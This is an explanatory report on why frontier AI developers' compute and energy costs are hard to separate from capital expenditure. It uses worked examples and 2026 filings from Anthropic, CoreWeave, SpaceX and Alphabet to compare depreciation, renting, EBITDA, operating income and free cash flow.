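# Why frontier AI developers' energy and compute costs are hard to separate from capital expenditure

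## How computing power is recorded in company accounts

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their models run on accelerators, which are chips for AI work such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. A cluster consists of thousands of these chips in a data centre, together with their networking, cooling and power supply. The computing power it provides, known as "compute", tends to be a developer's largest cost. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, when its revenue was $11.6 billion. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) quotes both figures from the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026, shortly before it sold shares to the public.

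How a company records the cost of computing power depends largely on whether it owns the machines. A company that buys accelerators records a purchase and deducts the cost from profit over several years, while a company that rents them records the rental charges. The owner also pays for electricity as a separate running cost, whereas a renter usually pays for it as part of the rent. Two developers that use the same amount of computing power can therefore publish very different accounts. An analyst has to adjust for these differences to separate energy and computing costs from investment in equipment.

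### Training and inference

Developers use compute for training and inference. Training produces a model by running enormous quantities of text and other data through accelerators, which adjust the model's internal numbers step by step until it performs well. Inference runs the finished model each time a user asks a chatbot a question or sets an AI agent to work on a task. A developer has to pay for training before the model earns anything, and the cost does not depend on how many customers later use the model. Inference costs grow with use, and revenue ordinarily grows with them.

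In economic terms, training looks more like building a factory and inference more like running one, but company accounts do not separate the two so neatly because the same machines can do both. In the prospectus passage that Forlini quotes, Anthropic says its ability to "develop, train, improve, and deploy frontier models" depends on access to compute. SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company that owns xAI, describes a similar mixture in a passage of its own prospectus, which the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his website. SpaceX was training its Grok 5 model at a site called Colossus II while it sold Anthropic access to capacity across that site and the older Colossus.

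The same accelerator can train a model in March and serve customers in April, but its purchase price or rent is a single sum. To state what training cost, a company has to allocate part of that sum to training, for instance by counting the hours the machines spent on each job. It also has to decide how to allocate the cost of idle hours.

### Owners, renters and suppliers

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the computing power they use. Anthropic's three main suppliers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and it has also rented from SpaceX since May 2026. Google, Meta and SpaceX mostly own the machines that train and run their models. Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and CoreWeave build clusters and rent them to other companies. This is one of several businesses for Microsoft and Amazon, but CoreWeave does little else. CoreWeave's revenue was $3.66 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to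 EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026).

Most of the companies play more than one of these main roles. Google supplies Anthropic with computing power from its own data centres but also rents roughly 110,000 Nvidia GPUs from SpaceX under a deal worth about $30 billion that runs to June 2029, according to EconoTimes. SpaceX is an owner that has become a large supplier. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, after two months at a reduced fee. Anthropic has also begun to acquire some equipment of its own through a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which partners provide the site and the power.

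Capital spending is harder to interpret when a company both develops models and rents out computing power. When Google or Microsoft buys accelerators, outsiders can seldom tell how many will run its own models and how many will run customers' models. Among the companies that own their chips, Meta is the clearest case. The accounting scholar Shivaram Rajgopal chose it when trying to reconstruct a company's stock of AI chips from public data, partly because Meta does not rent computing power to outsiders. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, argues that this makes its numbers easier to interpret.

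### How a purchase reaches the profit figure

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money that a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers. The cash leaves the company at once or within a short time, but the company does not count the whole sum as a cost of that year. It enters the asset on its balance sheet and charges the price to profit in instalments over the asset's useful life, meaning the number of years over which it expects to use the asset. The instalment for a given period is depreciation. (Amortisation is the same procedure for intangible assets such as software licences.)

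Rajgopal gives the example of a $40,000 chip. The chip adds $10,000 a year to reported expenses if the company expects to use it for four years, but $5,000 if it expects to use it for eight. The longer estimate raises profit even though the chip is the same. Companies estimate useful life themselves, and investors dispute the estimates for accelerators.

An operating expense is a cost that a company charges against profit in the period when it incurs it, such as rent, electricity or salaries. In published statements, companies often use the term more broadly to include depreciation, so a line labelled "total operating expenses" may well include part of the cost of equipment bought over several earlier years.

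Most large technology companies depreciate servers by the straight-line method, which charges the same amount every year. For a $10 billion cluster with a five-year life, the charge is $2 billion a year. National Law Review's *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (2025) points out that this method is an industry convention. Generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), the rules that American companies follow, allow any systematic and rational method, including one that charges more in the early years and less later. An asset's book value is its cost minus the depreciation so far, so the cluster would have a book value of $8 billion after one year of straight-line depreciation. That $8 billion is the part of the purchase price not yet charged against profit, not an estimate of what a buyer would pay for the machines.

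Depreciation also begins only when an asset is put into service. While a data centre is being built, or racks of accelerators are waiting for power, the company records what it has paid for them as construction in progress and charges no depreciation. At the end of 2025 the largest cloud companies held more than $100 billion of such assets, according to National Law Review. The depreciation in their accounts therefore reflected earlier, smaller investments, and the charges for the current round were still to come. If a company doubles its spending every year or so, this delay can raise reported profit considerably, even if the company does not lengthen its estimates of how long the equipment will last.

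### Three measures of how a company is doing

Analysts who discuss AI companies rely mostly on three figures, and each takes a different view of equipment.

EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation) is revenue minus running costs such as electricity, salaries and rent. Because it excludes depreciation, the purchase price of a company's own machines is never subtracted.

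Operating income is revenue minus operating costs, before interest and tax. Those costs include depreciation, which spreads the cost of owned equipment over its useful life. Because operating income excludes interest, a company that borrowed to buy its machines reports the same operating income as one that paid from savings.

Free cash flow is cash from operations minus capital expenditure. It falls by the full price of a machine when the company pays for it. Depreciation does not reduce it, because writing down the value of a chip uses no cash.

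American regulators treat EBITDA and operating income as performance measures, which show how much a business earned in a period, and free cash flow as a liquidity measure, which shows the money that came in and went out. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees what listed companies publish, requires them to present non-GAAP measures beside a GAAP counterpart. Cooley's *Non-GAAP Financial Metrics and Disclosures* (2025), a law firm guide, explains that a company reporting EBITDA must show net income next to it, and one reporting free cash flow must show its cash flows under GAAP.

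Free cash flow has no binding definition. The accounting firm Weaver's guide *Non-GAAP Financial Measures* gives the typical calculation, operating cash flow minus capital expenditures, and Deloitte's *4.11 Presentation of Free Cash Flow* adds that SEC staff expect each company to describe its own version and reconcile it with the official figures. The lack of a binding definition matters more for AI companies than it might for others, because they can lease equipment, and some leases add machines without any entry under capital expenditure.

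### One cluster in three sets of accounts

A simple example shows how much the measures can differ. A supplier buys a cluster for $10 billion and expects to use it for five years. Power and upkeep cost $0.4 billion a year. The supplier rents the whole cluster to an AI developer for $3 billion a year. For simplicity, the cluster starts work on the first day of the year, everyone pays in cash within the year, the machines are worth nothing after five years, and there is no interest or tax.

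In the first year the supplier receives $3 billion and spends $0.4 billion on power and upkeep, which leaves EBITDA of $2.6 billion. Subtracting $2 billion of straight-line depreciation gives operating income of $0.6 billion. Free cash flow excludes depreciation but includes the $10 billion purchase, so it is minus $7.4 billion.

The developer records a $3 billion operating expense and no capital expenditure. The expense reduces EBITDA, operating income and free cash flow by $3 billion each.

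Now suppose the developer had bought the cluster. Power and upkeep would reduce EBITDA by only $0.4 billion. Operating income would fall by $2.4 billion, because it also includes depreciation. The developer would spend $10.4 billion in cash in the first year.

| Effect in the first year ($ billion) | Supplier | Developer that rents | Developer that owns |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBITDA | +2.6 | −3.0 | −0.4 |
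| Operating income | +0.6 | −3.0 | −2.4 |
| Free cash flow | −7.4 | −3.0 | −10.4 |

When a developer rents computing power, the accounting is split between two companies. The developer records a steady cost, and the supplier records the hardware purchase and the margin. On every line, their figures add up to what a developer that owned the hardware would record.

Owning a cluster instead of renting it greatly changes how healthy a developer looks. Suppose the developer earns $4 billion in a year from customers who use its models on this cluster, and has no other costs. If it rented the cluster, its EBITDA, operating income and free cash flow would each be $1 billion. If it owned the cluster, its EBITDA would be $3.6 billion, its operating income $1.6 billion and its free cash flow minus $6.4 billion. Using correct figures, one analyst could describe the owner as keeping 90 cents of every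 dollar of revenue, and another could describe it as spending more than twice what it takes in. To compare two developers, a reader needs to know who owns the machines and which measure the comparison uses.

Renting also hides the cost of electricity. If the developer owned the hardware, its accounts would show $0.4 billion a year for power and upkeep. The $3 billion it pays in rent covers everything, and only the supplier knows how much of that went on energy.

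Over the full five years, the supplier collects $15 billion, pays $2 billion for power and upkeep and $10 billion for the cluster, and has $3 billion left. Its operating income and free cash flow differ in timing, but each totals $3 billion. Free cash flow is minus $7.4 billion in the first year and plus $2.6 billion in each of the next four. EBITDA totals $13 billion because it does not deduct the $10 billion purchase.

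The developer pays $15 billion in rent for machines that would have cost it $12 billion to buy and run. The extra $3 billion compensates the supplier for putting up the money and for the risk that the machines break, become outdated or go unrented, although contracts can shift part of that risk back to the developer. The supplier may not keep much of the $3 billion. If it had borrowed the $10 billion at 6 percent, the first year's interest would be $0.6 billion, which would use up its entire operating income.

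Growth also makes free cash flow harder to interpret. If the supplier buys one such cluster every year, its free cash flow is minus $7.4 billion in the first year, minus $4.8 billion in the second and minus $2.2 billion in the third, even though every cluster is profitable. It turns positive in the fourth year. In the fifth year the supplier runs five clusters and free cash flow reaches $3 billion, the same as its operating income. If it then stops growing and only replaces the oldest cluster each year, the two figures stay equal. Negative free cash flow can therefore be a sign of either fast growth or a bad business, and it is difficult to tell which from a single year's accounts.

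### The same pattern in real accounts

CoreWeave is a real company similar to the hypothetical supplier. In the second quarter of 2026, CoreWeave (2026) reported revenue of $2,575 million and adjusted EBITDA of $1,510 million, or 59 percent of revenue. "Adjusted" means that the company left out some costs of its own choosing, mainly $165 million of pay in shares. Like every version of EBITDA, the figure also leaves out depreciation and amortisation, which came to $1,393 million. With both costs included, the company made an operating loss of $49 million.

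CoreWeave's free cash flow was even further from the headline figure, at about minus $5.7 billion. Its operations brought in $679 million during the quarter, and it spent $6,422 million on property and equipment. Interest, which the profit measures above all exclude, cost $640 million, and the company made a net loss of $626 million.

CoreWeave keeps a smaller share of its revenue as operating income than the supplier in the example, which keeps a fifth. It has sales staff, administration and leases that the example leaves out, and it is adding capacity quickly. By the third quarter, growth had brought it an operating income of $207 million, but net interest had risen to $846 million and the net loss to $709 million. For 2026 as a whole, the company expected revenue of $13 billion to $13.3 billion and capital expenditure of $37 billion to $39 billion, almost three times as much.

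Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 resemble those of a company that rents its computing power. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), which draws on the prospectus, reports $3.93 billion in operating cash flow and $482 million in capital expenditure, leaving about $3.45 billion in free cash flow. That capital expenditure was less than a tenth of what Anthropic paid for compute in the second quarter alone.

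SpaceX rents computing power to AI developers, so it records their payments as revenue and its spending on the equipment as capital expenditure. EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) reports those two figures for the third quarter of 2026 from the company's filing. Some of the equipment runs SpaceX's own Grok models and some serves other companies. At the full monthly rate, the agreement Anthropic signed in May would bring SpaceX $3.75 billion a quarter, equal to about half of the segment's revenue.

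Anthropic did collect the cash behind its positive free cash flow, but the figure depends heavily on its decision to rent computing equipment rather than buy it. In the example, $3 billion of yearly rent corresponds to $10 billion of equipment. At that ratio, which is only a rough guide, a compute bill of $5.6 billion a quarter corresponds to about $75 billion of equipment. If Anthropic had bought even 25% of that equipment during the half-year, the purchase would have cost more than its free cash flow and entire compute bill for the period combined.

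## The case for judging AI developers on operating profit and adjusted earnings

AI companies usually ask investors to judge them on operating income, or an adjusted version of it, and to treat capital expenditure as spending on growth. They argue that if a company buys accelerators in December for customers who will arrive in March, deducting the full price in December would subtract a cost of next year's sales from this year's revenue. Depreciation avoids that mismatch by spreading the price over the years the accelerators are in use.

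The faster a company's equipment spending grows, the more the choice of measure matters. Suppose a company doubles that spending every year and expects each machine to last five years. If it spends $16 billion this year, it spent $8 billion, $4 billion, $2 billion and $1 billion in the four years before. This year's depreciation is a fifth of each of the five sums, or $6.2 billion in total. An investor who deducts the full $16 billion instead counts 2.6 times as much cost, and the company could look deeply unprofitable even if every machine earned well over its purchase price. If spending grows by 50 percent a year, the multiple is 1.9, and if spending is flat, the two figures are equal.

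This defence holds only if the machines last and generate revenue for as long as the company assumes. Anthropic relies on it less than a company that owns its machines, because it rents most of its computing power and deducts the rent from operating income immediately.

### Anthropic's results in 2026

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the SEC on October 26, with results through the end of June, and added third-quarter results in an amendment on November 2. Citing the first version, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $4.731 billion in the first quarter and $11.555 billion in the second. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter but an operating loss of $693 million over the half-year, which implies a first-quarter loss of about $1.67 billion. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating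 loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.956 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. The interim statements are unaudited.

Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half, according to the company filing cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra, gives $9.863 billion for the third quarter alone.

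Tully reports adjusted operating income of $1.62 billion in the first half. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* that it rose by $300 million in the third quarter to $2.5 billion. The approximate figures below are calculated from these totals by subtraction.

| $ billion, 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
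| Revenue | 4.73 | 11.56 | 16.96 |
| Compute and infrastructure expense | about 3.4 | about 5.6 | 9.86 |
| Other operating expenses | about 3.0 | about 5.0 | about 7.7 |
| Operating income | about −1.67 | 0.97 | −0.57 |
| Adjusted operating income | about −0.6 | about 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | about 1.4 | 2.08 | 1.72 |

Anthropic's adjusted figure excludes pay in shares and non-cash charitable contributions but still includes all compute costs, including the full rent on the company's machines. Over the first nine months, the adjustment turned an operating loss of $1.26 billion into an adjusted profit of about $4.1 billion.

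Adjusted earnings are useful for following the cost of computing power from one quarter to the next, but they overstate what the business earns for its owners because they leave out stock pay. The case for removing stock pay is that it uses no cash and that its recorded cost depends on a share price that has risen very quickly. But employees accept shares in place of salary, and issuing those shares leaves existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company. Stock pay came to $2.2 billion in the first half of 2026 for a workforce of about 5,300, or roughly $415,000 per person. A company that paid its staff only in cash would have to deduct most of that amount.

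Operating income already leaves out the largest item in Anthropic's accounts. The company's net loss in the third quarter was $23.3 billion, of which $21.9 billion came from changes in the value of convertible notes (loans that turn into shares) and similar instruments. The notes become more costly on paper when the company becomes more valuable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, dismisses the equivalent loss for the first half, arguing that the notes have in effect already become shares. The companies are right on this point, since the loss doesn't show whether customers pay enough to cover the cost of the machines.

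### The compute efficiency ratio

Anthropic also publishes a measure it calls "compute efficiency", which is revenue divided by compute and infrastructure expense. The ratio was 0.4 in the first quarter of 2025, when compute cost 251 percent of revenue. It rose to a little under 0.7 by the last quarter of that year, about 1.4 in the first quarter of 2026, and 2.08 in the second.

Most of that improvement came from revenue. Anthropic's figures for 2025 imply that it took in about $2 billion in the fourth quarter and spent about $3 billion on compute. In the following quarter, revenue more than doubled, while compute expense rose by just over 10%. This fits the companies' view that sales catch up with capacity a developer had to secure in advance.

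Anthropic may have got more revenue from nearly the same spending because its models became cheaper to run, or because it moved machines from training to serving paying customers. The ratio does not distinguish between these explanations. Moving machines would raise the ratio at once but might leave the company with a weaker model a year later. Sacra warns that the expense includes more than the spending on serving customers' requests, so the ratio does not establish a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers).

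Dina (2026) points out in *Anthropic expects a second adjusted profit as its IPO nears* that Anthropic has a separate margin of 80 percent that excludes the cost of training its models. Compute costs were 48 percent of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, so a margin that included all of them could not have exceeded 52 percent. Operating income is the better measure here because it includes the costs of both training and inference, so it does not depend on how the company divides a machine's time between them.

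Anthropic's ratio of revenue to compute costs is also hard to compare with OpenAI's because the two companies record some sales differently. Anthropic counts the full value of sales made through cloud companies as revenue and records the cloud companies' cut as an expense, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share of certain sales, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). Suppose a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud company, which keeps $20, and the developer spends $50 on compute. Under Anthropic's method, revenue is $100 and the ratio is 2, provided that the cloud company's cut isn't counted as a compute cost. A developer that recorded only its own $80 would report a ratio of 1.6. Both would have $30 left, so the choice of method changes the ratio but not operating income in dollars.

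A ratio above 1 does not guarantee a profit, because the remainder has to cover salaries, sales costs and other expenses. Given those expenses, Anthropic needed a ratio of about 1.8 to break even in the third quarter, but it reached 1.72.

### Why the second-quarter profit became a loss

Anthropic attributes the third-quarter loss mainly to two items, according to the amended filing quoted by Rijo. The company spent $5.0 billion on computing power rented at short notice, which "currently costs significantly more" than similar capacity under its multi-year contracts. It also recorded $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' charitable donations.

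The donation charge is larger than the $1.54 billion fall in operating income. Between the two quarters, revenue rose by $5.4 billion, compute costs by about $4.3 billion, and other expenses by about $2.6 billion, most of it donation matching. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Its operating margin would have been a little over 8 percent, almost exactly the same as in the second quarter.

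The adjusted figures show that more expensive compute hurt the business. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the adjusted operating margin fell from 19 percent to 15 percent, largely because of the short-term compute. The ordinary operating margin, excluding only the donation charge, hardly changed. Stock pay stayed at a little over $1 billion a quarter while revenue grew by almost half, so it fell as a share of revenue and hid the higher cost of compute.

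Press accounts differ on what the $5.0 billion represents. In the filing, it is the total Anthropic spent on short-term compute, about half of its spending on computing power that quarter. Deutscher describes it as a charge that Anthropic took because it had to buy hardware at a premium, but the premium is only part of the $5.0 billion, and the filing doesn't state how much. If short-term compute cost 25 percent more than compute under multi-year contracts, the same capacity under those contracts would have cost $4.0 billion, and Anthropic would have made a profit of about $0.4 billion. At a premium of 50 percent, it would have saved about $1.7 billion. At any premium above roughly 13 percent, using multi-year contracts instead would have eliminated the operating loss.

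A premium of about 50 percent would also explain the whole fall in the compute efficiency ratio if the second quarter contained no such compute. But price reductions and contractual discounts caused some of the fall. Anthropic estimates that they lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Adding that amount back would raise the ratio from 1.72 to 1.78.

It is unclear whether the premium is temporary. According to Deutscher, Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it. It therefore had to plan for the summer of 2026 during the first nine months of 2025, when its quarterly revenue was between $0.4 billion and $1.4 billion. Quarterly revenue then reached $17 billion, which no sensible plan would have covered. Anthropic expects to replace the short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as its own dedicated infrastructure opens, and it has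 signed commitments of about $895 billion, mostly for this purpose. But if demand keeps exceeding its plans, it will keep renting at short notice, and the premium will be a normal cost of growing this fast. An analyst who excludes the premium as a one-off is assuming that Anthropic will soon forecast demand much more accurately.

### Cash flow in the same period

The cash figures support the companies' view more than the operating result does. In the first half, operations generated $3.93 billion in cash and free cash flow was about $3.45 billion, although operating income was negative. Sacra puts operating cash flow for the first nine months at $6.6 billion, compared with minus $2 billion a year earlier. That implies about $2.7 billion in the third quarter, the quarter of the operating loss.

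Mowshowitz concludes from the first-half cash flow that Anthropic is profitable, and adds that it has spent very little of the money investors gave it. By the end of June it had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion. This is strong evidence that the company had relied far less on its investors' money than its net losses suggest.

Operating cash flow is weaker evidence of profit. In the first half, it exceeded operating income by about $4.6 billion. Stock-based pay explains $2.2 billion of the difference. The rest has to come from items such as other non-cash charges, interest on the company's large cash holdings, and the timing of payments from customers and to suppliers. A company growing this fast can collect money before it pays the related bills, and that benefit shrinks when growth slows.

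Capital expenditure explains none of this difference and takes little from Anthropic's free cash flow, because it is such a small part of the company's spending. Deducting all first-half capex would have changed the result by less than half a billion dollars. The dispute over how to treat equipment therefore hardly affects Anthropic's past results. It matters for the companies that own the machines, and it will matter for Anthropic as it acquires more of its own.

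### How rent carries depreciation into a developer's operating income

A supplier that buys machines has to recover their price through the rent it charges customers. In the example of the $10 billion cluster, the $3 billion rent covers $2 billion of depreciation, $0.4 billion of power and upkeep, and $0.6 billion for the supplier's interest and profit. The developer records no depreciation on the cluster, but its rent includes the supplier's depreciation, which therefore reduces both the developer's EBITDA and its operating income.

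Anthropic's third-quarter accounts would look very different if it owned the machines. Applying the example's proportions to its $9.86 billion compute bill gives about $6.6 billion of depreciation, $1.3 billion of power and upkeep, and $2 billion of interest and profit for suppliers. If Anthropic owned everything, it would deduct only the $1.3 billion when calculating EBITDA. Its adjusted EBITDA would be about $11 billion, or 65 percent of revenue. Its adjusted operating income would be about $4.5 billion, or 26 percent of revenue, compared with the 15 percent it reported. These proportions are only a rough guide, particularly because half the bill was for short-term compute at higher prices, but the effect is too large to depend on the details.

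Operating income is a demanding test for a developer that rents its accelerators. The developer cannot raise the figure by assuming that the chips will last longer, because it does not set their depreciation schedule. The rent it deducts covers its suppliers' borrowing costs as well as the chips.

Anthropic's results do depend on the terms of its contracts. Before the company published its prospectus, when a projected second-quarter operating profit of $559 million was circulating, the newsletter Analytics Drift pointed out that SpaceX had charged Anthropic a reduced rate in May and June. At the full rate of $1.25 billion a month, those two months would have cost $2.5 billion, so a discount of about 39 percent would have equalled the entire $974 million operating profit that Anthropic eventually reported. The size of the discount matters less if Anthropic was paying less for fewer machines,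 as is common while a supplier is still bringing machines into service.

### What EBITDA leaves out at CoreWeave and SpaceX

EBITDA omits the main cost for companies that own their computing hardware. In the second quarter of 2026, CoreWeave reported adjusted EBITDA of 59 percent of revenue, but depreciation and amortisation came to 54 percent of revenue. Capital expenditure that quarter was 4.6 times depreciation and amortisation.

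CoreWeave's ratio of capex to depreciation is well above 2.6, the ratio for a company that doubles its spending every year and puts all its equipment into service immediately. CoreWeave's spending has grown faster than that, and some of it goes on equipment that is not yet in service. Growth explains much of the gap between its capex and its depreciation, but it also means that a great deal of depreciation has yet to be recorded.

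CoreWeave's margins improved in the third quarter, and two descriptions of the results show how much depends on the measure. *CoreWeave hits double-digit margins a quarter ahead of schedule* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) quotes the chief executive, Michael Intrator, calling it "a breakout quarter" in which adjusted operating margins reached double digits earlier than planned. *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026) quotes an analyst who called CoreWeave "a structurally challenged business". Intrator's measure counts depreciation as a cost, so it is a much better guide than EBITDA, but it excludes stock pay and interest. With stock pay and CoreWeave's other adjustments counted, the operating margin was a little under 6 percent, while net interest was 23 percent of revenue, about four times operating income.

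CoreWeave can argue that customers have already contracted for much of the capacity it is building. EconoTimes reports a backlog of about $132.5 billion, roughly ten times the revenue CoreWeave expects for 2026. If customers honour those contracts and the equipment stays useful, new capacity should bring in revenue to pay the interest. But the backlog is revenue before costs, and CoreWeave will have to buy and finance more equipment to earn it.

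Interest also complicates comparing CoreWeave and Anthropic on operating income. When Anthropic's suppliers borrow to buy accelerators, the rent Anthropic pays has to help cover their interest, which lowers Anthropic's operating income. CoreWeave's own interest is deducted only after operating income. An adjusted operating margin of 15 percent at Anthropic and one of slightly over 10 percent at CoreWeave are therefore less close than they look, because only Anthropic's is calculated after the cost of financing the machines. For an owner with heavy debts, operating income minus interest is fairer to compare with a renter's operating income.

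If SpaceX's AI segment spread its $16.44 billion of third-quarter capital expenditure over five years, those purchases would add about $0.8 billion to depreciation each quarter once the equipment was in service. That is over a tenth of the segment's current quarterly revenue, and EBITDA would exclude all of it. The quarterly charge would be lower if some of the money went on buildings, which last longer than chips.

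If analysts use EBITDA for both SpaceX and Anthropic, the purchase price of the machines SpaceX rents to Anthropic is left out of both companies' figures. At the contract's full price, which SiliconANGLE (2026) reported from SpaceX's prospectus, Anthropic's EBITDA falls by $3.75 billion a quarter. SpaceX's rises by about $3.25 billion if power and upkeep take the same share of the rent as in the example. Their combined EBITDA therefore falls by only about $0.5 billion a quarter, although they are using up machines worth many times that. Operating income does account for the purchase price, because SpaceX has to deduct depreciation from what Anthropic pays.

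### What the disclosure rules require

In published questions and answers revised in December 2022, the SEC's staff says that an adjusted performance measure can mislead if it excludes normal, recurring cash operating expenses that the company needs to run its business. The staff may treat an expense as recurring even if it arises only occasionally and at irregular intervals. These interpretations of the rules do not have the force of law, but companies that ignore them can expect questions about their filings.

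Rent for computing power fits that description closely. An AI developer that published an "adjusted profit before compute" would leave out its largest cash cost, and removing only the premium on short-term compute would face much the same objection. Anthropic's adjusted operating income removes only non-cash items, which this part of the guidance doesn't cover.

Depreciation is outside it too, as a non-cash expense. The SEC's rules generally forbid a company to present a liquidity measure that leaves out charges it must settle in cash, but they explicitly exempt EBITDA, which leaves out interest and tax. A company that makes further exclusions must call the result "adjusted EBITDA" or something similar.

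The same machines are therefore treated differently depending on whether a company owns or rents them. An owner of the $10 billion cluster may publish a profit measure that omits its $2 billion of yearly depreciation, but SEC staff could consider a renter's measure misleading if it omitted the $3 billion of rent. The distinction is generally reasonable because depreciation is an estimate, while rent is an amount the company is billed. But it serves readers poorly when equipment wears out or becomes outdated within a few years and the owner has to replace it to stay in business. The SEC does not vouch for the numbers in a prospectus, and the cover of Anthropic's filing carries the standard warning that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

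A new accounting rule, ASU 2024-03, will make depreciation easier to find. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes GAAP, issued it in November 2024. Listed companies often group costs by purpose, under headings such as "cost of revenue" or "research and development", so readers cannot see how much of each is salaries and how much is equipment. The rule requires these companies to break down each such line in a note to the accounts, showing any inventory purchases, employee compensation, depreciation, and amortisation of intangible assets it includes. They must also describe the remainder in words.

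If an AI company owns its machines and its expense lines separate research from serving customers, the note should show how much depreciation falls under each. That would give outsiders a first official view of how the company divides its equipment between the two. The rule will help less with rented machines, because the required categories include neither rented computing power nor electricity. It also applies to the lines of the company-wide income statement, so it will not require SpaceX to separate its AI segment's depreciation from that of its rockets and satellites.

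The requirement applies to annual reports for financial years starting after December 15, 2026, and to quarterly reports in financial years starting after December 15, 2027. A company that reports by calendar year will first have to publish the breakdown in early 2028, in its annual report for 2027.

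## The case for counting capital expenditure as a running cost

Sceptics reply that operating income overstates the profitability of any company that has to keep buying accelerators to keep its customers. If it stopped buying, its models would soon be slower or weaker than its rivals', so the purchases are as much a cost of staying in business as salaries and electricity. Operating income reflects these purchases only through depreciation, which covers just part of what the company bought in earlier years, when it was smaller and bought less.

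Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects this kind of competition. He told investors in October 2026 that six to eight frontier models of similar quality would coexist over the next two or three years, and that most businesses would use several of them (鲍, 2026, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*). A customer that already uses several models can easily move work away from one that has fallen behind.

In the strictest form of their argument, sceptics deduct the period's entire capital expenditure instead of depreciation, because deducting both would count every machine twice. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had operating income of $40.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, after $8.4 billion of depreciation on property and equipment. It spent $51.4 billion on new property and equipment that quarter, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026).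 Deducting that spending instead of the depreciation would turn the profit into a loss of $2.4 billion.

This version is hard to defend because it counts spending on a data centre that opens in 2028 as a cost of serving customers in 2026. A more careful sceptic asks how much of the spending a company needs just to maintain its current position.

### Owner earnings and maintenance capex

Warren Buffett set out a measure for this, which he called "owner earnings", in his 1986 letter to Berkshire Hathaway shareholders. As Rajgopal describes it, the calculation starts with reported profit, adds back depreciation and similar non-cash charges, and subtracts maintenance capex, the spending a company needs to keep its competitive position and sales volume. Buffett admitted that maintenance capex can only be estimated.

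The supplier with the $10 billion cluster has operating income of $0.6 billion a year after $2 billion of depreciation, so it earns $2.6 billion before any charge for equipment. If it can keep its customers by buying an identical cluster every five years, maintenance capex averages $2 billion a year and owner earnings are $0.6 billion, the same as operating income. If it has to spend $15 billion on a better cluster each time to keep them, maintenance capex averages $3 billion a year and owner earnings are negative $0.4 billion. Its reported operating income is the same in both cases until it buys the second cluster.

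Investors often use depreciation as a stand-in for maintenance capex. Rajgopal points out that this works when technology and prices are stable, which is not the case for accelerators. The cost of a given amount of computing falls quickly, which makes old capacity cheaper to replace. If that cost fell by 30 percent a year, the supplier could replace the full capacity of its $10 billion cluster for about $1.7 billion after five years. On that view, depreciation overstates maintenance capex, and the companies' reported profits are too low.

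But customers who can rent a newer and faster cluster elsewhere won't pay the old price for the old amount of work. Buffett's definition includes competitive position, so maintenance capex covers whatever the supplier has to spend to keep level with its rivals. If they each spend another $10 billion on new machines, it probably has to do the same, even though it ends up with about six times as much computing power. Most of the disagreement about maintenance capex is over whether to count the $1.7 billion or the $10 billion.

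### How depreciation lags behind spending

Depreciation lags spending by several years. Suppose a company spends $10 billion, $20 billion and $40 billion on equipment in three successive years, and then $40 billion every year. It depreciates each purchase over five years by the straight-line method, starting in the year of purchase. The last column of the table shows the same purchases if they enter service a year later.

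| Year | Capital expenditure ($ billion) | Depreciation ($ billion) | Depreciation with a one-year delay ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 40 | 14 | 6 |
| 4 | 40 | 22 | 14 |
| 5 | 40 | 30 | 22 |
| 6 | 40 | 36 | 30 |
| 7 | 40 | 40 | 36 |

Spending stops rising in year 3, but depreciation almost triples over the following four years. By the end of year 3 the company has spent $70 billion and charged only $22 billion of it against profit.

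Suppose the company earns $45 billion a year before depreciation, and that this never changes because the new machines only help it keep its existing customers. Its operating income is $31 billion in year 3 and $5 billion in year 7. Ignoring tax, its free cash flow is $5 billion in each of those years. An investor who looked at free cash flow in year 3 would have seen the $5 billion figure that operating income did not show until year 7.

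The example comes out very differently if the new machines bring in new customers. The company's equipment in service, measured at purchase price, grows from $70 billion in year 3 to $200 billion in year 7. If earnings before depreciation grew in proportion, they would reach about $129 billion in year 7, and operating income would be $89 billion. The year 3 accounts are the same in both cases. The lag is therefore a warning only if the company needs the new equipment to keep the revenue it already has.

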